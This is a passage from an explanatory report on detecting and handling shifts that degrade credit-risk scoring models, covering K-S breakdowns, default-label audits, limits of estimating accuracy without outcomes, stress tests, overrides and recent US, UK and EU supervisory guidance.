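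In a vintage of 10,000 loans, the lender would expect 150 to be late, and chance would typically move that number by about 12. A count of 240 is a clear sign of change. In a vintage of 1,000 loans, 24 late loans instead of 15 is only 2.3 standard deviations above expectation. A lender that watches dozens of small vintages will sometimes see a gap that large when nothing has changed.

The forecast also assumes that the ratio of late loans to defaults stays the same. The forecast is least reliable when something other than the borrower's finances keeps the loan current, such as a pandemic payment pause or refinancing in a housing boom.

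When defaults begin to arrive, a lender can detect that its model predicted the wrong number of them well before it can detect that the model ranks borrowers poorly. Suppose a lender expects 50 defaults among 5,000 loans and records 100. The excess is about seven standard deviations if defaults are independent. An AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) near 0.75, estimated from the same loans, would have a standard error of about 0.03, so an apparent fall to 0.70 could still be chance. Defaults in a recession are not independent, so both measurements are less certain than these figures suggest.

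### Breaking down a fall in the K-S statistic

Lenders often track ranking with the K-S statistic, the measure that FICO uses. If 60% of defaulters and 25% of other borrowers score below 640, and no other score gives a wider gap, the K-S is 35%. Wang's framework for explaining a fall in this figure has four steps:

1. Check that the fall is real. The validator redraws both samples many times and recalculates the percentage change. The analysis continues only if the whole 95% interval is worse than the lender's limit, which was a 20% fall in Wang's simulations.
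2. Remove the effect of business changes. The validator leaves out products that existed in only one period and reweights the rest of the old sample to match the current product mix.
3. Remove the effect of changes in borrowers. A classifier learns to distinguish old borrowers from new ones, and its estimates become weights. With samples of equal size, an old borrower whom the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 3.
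4. Treat whatever remains as deterioration of the model, and decide whether to recalibrate or rebuild it.

Wang tested the steps on simulated data in which the cause was known.

| Simulated change | K-S before | K-S after | Change left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two products swap shares, from 70:30 to 30:70 | 59.8% | 45.8% | −1.5% |
| One product replaces another | 68.9% | 55.0% | −1.4% |
| High-risk borrowers rise from 35% to 75% of the total | 51.3% | 21.5% | +4% |
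| Same borrowers, but scores separate them less well | 74.6% | 27.3% | −64% |

The framework identified the right cause each time, but the simulations were simple and Wang did not apply it to real loans. The last case suggests that real data would be harder to diagnose. The old and new borrowers had identical characteristics by design, so the classifier's AUC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.644, which a validator could have mistaken for a covariate shift.

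In the third case, the mix of borrowers accounts for the whole fall in K-S from 51% to 21.5%, but the scorecard still separates the lender's current customers poorly. The lender may need new inputs that distinguish among high-risk borrowers.

The framework also starts only when the K-S falls, so a base-rate shift that doubles everyone's odds of default would never trigger it, because the K-S stays the same. The K-S also requires outcomes from both periods, so the breakdown can explain a problem only after the defaults have arrived.

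### Auditing the default label

Lenders choose how to define default, so the number of defaults can change when a lender changes its definition or the way it applies it. If a lender starts to count loans as defaulted at 60 days late instead of 90, its default rate rises even though its customers behave as before. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, treat the default label as a stand-in for credit risk that may become less reliable. Their audit looks for changes in how the label relates to borrowers' characteristics.

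They fixed their models, thresholds and rules of interpretation before they looked at the results, which limits the scope for explaining results away afterwards. They fitted a logit, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model to 134,804 LendingClub loans issued in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans issued in 2016. The audit has five checks:

- Compare each model's AUC on the 2016 loans with its AUC on 2013 loans held back from fitting.
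- Compare it with a new model trained on 2016 loans, to find out how much there was to learn from the newer data.
- Measure calibration before and after a change to the constant alone.
- Measure whether the link between each single characteristic and default has become stronger or weaker.
- Alter some of the labels on purpose, to find out how large a change the audit can detect.

The logit ranked borrowers about as well on the 2016 loans (AUC 0.653) as on the 2013 loans (0.637), and models trained on 2016 loans did better by only 0.008 to 0.016. Calibration worsened because the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The average calibration error was 7.1 to 8.1 points, and adjusting the constant cut it to between 0.5 and 2.9. This is the pattern of a base-rate shift. The odds of default rose by 64%, which corresponds to adding about 0.5 to the constant.

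In the last check, Shoeibi and colleagues relabelled 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of loans according to a rule based on credit scores and debt relative to income. Only the largest change was clearly detectable, and only with the random forests. Relabelling 4.6% of loans affects about a fifth as many loans as defaulted in 2016, so the audit could miss a substantial shift.

Like Tiwari's data, this audit included only loans with a final status, and the release does not include the length of each loan. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether borrowers had become riskier or whether the 2016 sample contained too many early defaults. Their correction to the constant also used the 2016 outcomes, so a lender could not have made it in 2016.

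LendingClub's definition of default stayed the same throughout, so the study did not test the audit on a real change of definition. A lender can handle such a change more simply by recalculating old outcomes under the new definition before comparing them with new ones.

### Why applicants' data alone cannot measure accuracy

Even with a better statistic than the PSI, a lender would still need default outcomes. Before any new loans have defaulted, the lender has the outcomes of its old loans, its model, and the characteristics of its new applicants. Suppose the applicants fall into two equal groups and the model predicts default rates of 2% and 10%. The table shows two possible futures.

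| | Model's prediction | Default rate if the old pattern holds | Default rate if the pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Group B | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| All applicants | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| AUC | | 0.68 | 0.32 |

On the day the applicants arrive, the lender can observe only what is the same in both futures. Any calculation from those observations gives the same answer in both, so an estimate of the AUC must be wrong in at least one. The lender can avoid this only by assuming that one of the futures will not happen.

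The same applies to methods that explain a model's predictions. Tiwari found that the inputs ranked in almost the same order of importance in 2017 and 2018, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The calculation uses only the model and the borrowers' characteristics, not whether they defaulted, so the order would have been just as stable if the pattern of default had reversed.

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that adapting a model to a new population without outcome data from it can fail, even if the relation between characteristics and outcomes stays the same and the two populations look similar by a standard measure. To guarantee success, some single rule of the kind being fitted must also work well on both populations, which the lender cannot check without those outcomes.

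Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that estimating a model's accuracy on new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for that data. Every method of estimating it therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how the data has changed.

Assumptions can still be useful, and an example shows how much depends on them. Suppose 5% of applicants will default, and a scorecard flags 60% of them and 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 12.5% of all applicants. One month, it flags 15%.

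If the lender assumes a covariate shift, flagged and unflagged borrowers keep their old default rates of 24% and 2.3%. The new default rate is

0.15 × 24% + 0.85 × 2.3% = 5.5%

If the lender instead assumes that only the overall default rate has changed, so that defaulters and survivors keep their old profiles, the new rate π must satisfy

0.15 = 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π)

which gives π = 10%. The same data produce a forecast of 5.5% or 10%, depending on the assumption. Lipton and colleagues developed the second calculation into a general method in 2018. Tasche tried both assumptions on S&P's ratings for 2010, and both forecasts were more than three points too high.

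A lender often has outside information that favours one assumption. For example, a new advertising campaign would mainly change the mix of applicants, while mass layoffs would change the level of default. Without that information, the lender can use the two forecasts as a range and wait for the first missed payments. At the earlier ratio of one to four, 1.4% of loans would be late after three months under the first assumption and 2.5% under the second.

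Garg and colleagues' own method estimates a model's accuracy on new data from the confidence of its predictions. They find the confidence level that makes the share of old cases above it equal to the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same level is the estimated accuracy. For example, if a model was right on 90% of old cases, and 90% of them had a confidence above 0.7, the level is 0.7. If 82% of new cases are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

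In tests, mostly on images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it assumes that a given confidence level still corresponds to the same accuracy. If every borrower's odds of default double while the mix of applicants stays the same, the model's confidence levels don't change, so the method predicts no change in accuracy.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou took a less restrictive approach in 2022. They allow the default rate and a few borrower characteristics to change together, and assume that the remaining characteristics keep the same relation to default and to those few. This covers more kinds of shift, but a lender still cannot confirm the assumption until loans default.

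### Testing a model in several regimes

Because monitoring cannot detect every shift in time, a lender also needs to know beforehand how its model behaves when conditions change. It can fit the model to each past regime and test it on all the others, as Kiefer and Mayock did with 13 years of mortgages. A single out-of-time test on those loans could have looked good or bad depending on the years chosen, but testing every combination gives the range of errors, including the worst.

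The small number of regimes limits what even a full grid can establish. A model that fails in half of all recessions would still have about a 6% chance of passing all four American recessions since 1990, so a perfect record over that period is encouraging but far from proof.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, gave a similar warning about machine learning. Its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) slides point out that when a model is fitted and tested on data from the same unrepresentative sample, the test may not reveal that the model works badly for people outside that sample. They add that common tests assume stable conditions, which often do not exist.

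Stress scenarios test a model under conditions that have not occurred. They cannot establish that a prediction is right, but they can reveal absurd behavior without waiting for defaults. By entering a severe recession, a lender could have found in an afternoon that higher unemployment lowered the predicted default risk in Leow and Crook's pre-crisis model, or that a tree model's predictions stopped rising beyond the range of its data.

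The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* defines a model's operating boundaries as the range of the data used to estimate it, including how the inputs moved together. Under these principles, banks should assume that using a model outside that range, for example in a severe economic shock, increases the risk of error.

How inputs move together matters in practice. In 2020, an American lender's records might have included similarly high unemployment and similar improvements in household finances, but the combination was new.

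### Limits on use and human overrides

Once a lender knows which loans fall outside the data its model was trained on, it can limit its reliance on the model for them, for example by capping their volume. An unexpected rise from 5% to 10% in the default rate of a new kind of loan adds half a percentage point to the portfolio's default rate if those loans make up 10% of the portfolio, and two points if they make up 40%. Upstart had no such cap during its rapid growth in 2021.

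The PRA expects banks to decide in advance what level of performance is acceptable, when a breach calls for recalibrating or rebuilding a model, and how they would restrict or prohibit its use. In its 2025 slides, it also suggests approving a simpler fallback model beforehand and being able to switch a model off in extreme cases. In March 2020, some online lenders appear to have had no option except switching their models off.

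Managers can also override a model by raising every predicted default rate to allow for a coming recession, without changing how the model ranks borrowers. This is a reasonable response when the overall default rate will probably rise, and they can do it before any defaults occur. But it relies on a forecast, and in 2020 American banks' forecasts led them to set aside too much for loan losses.

Alternatively, a loan officer can override the model and approve or refuse individual borrowers, which changes the ranking. This may help, because the Swedish and American studies found that bank ratings involving human judgement ranked companies better in bad times. Neither study measured overrides directly.

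A lender can test its own overrides by recording each one and comparing the outcome with the model's prediction. This is simple for approvals, but refused loans have no outcome to compare, so a lender that records only its successes among approved loans will learn little about whether its officers refuse the right people.

### What supervisors ask for in late 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on which Wang based the K-S framework. They describe monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, the relevance of the data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, a bank may need to adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. When a bank has to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

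The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

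In Britain, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on May 17, 2024, and the online rulebook still listed it on November 11, 2026. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it covers all the models they use for business decisions.

The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) made small changes in April. Firms that newly receive permission to use their own capital models have 12 months to meet the expectations. Firms with that permission must now also assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 instead of a separate set of principles.

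The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets binding rules for euro-area banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The borrowers and lending standards in a bank's data must be comparable with its current ones, and the data must come from economic conditions relevant to current and foreseeable ones. Banks must also regularly compare actual default rates with their estimates for each rating grade. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks, explains how it applies these rules in its guide to internal models. It revised the guide in July 2025 and added a section on machine learning.

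The European rule on comparable borrowers is the closest to what a PSI measures, and Potgieter and colleagues cite the European Central Bank among the supervisors that require this similarity. The requirement for relevant economic conditions is harder to meet because a bank must judge what is foreseeable. Neither the American nor the British guidance sets a PSI limit or a minimum number of regimes for testing.

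In an October 2025 discussion of machine learning with 21 firms, the PRA (2025) said that six-monthly monitoring may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves, because many small changes can add up to a model that nobody has validated. More frequent checks would detect changes in the model, its inputs and early payments sooner, but the defaults on a 24-month loan would take just as long to arrive.
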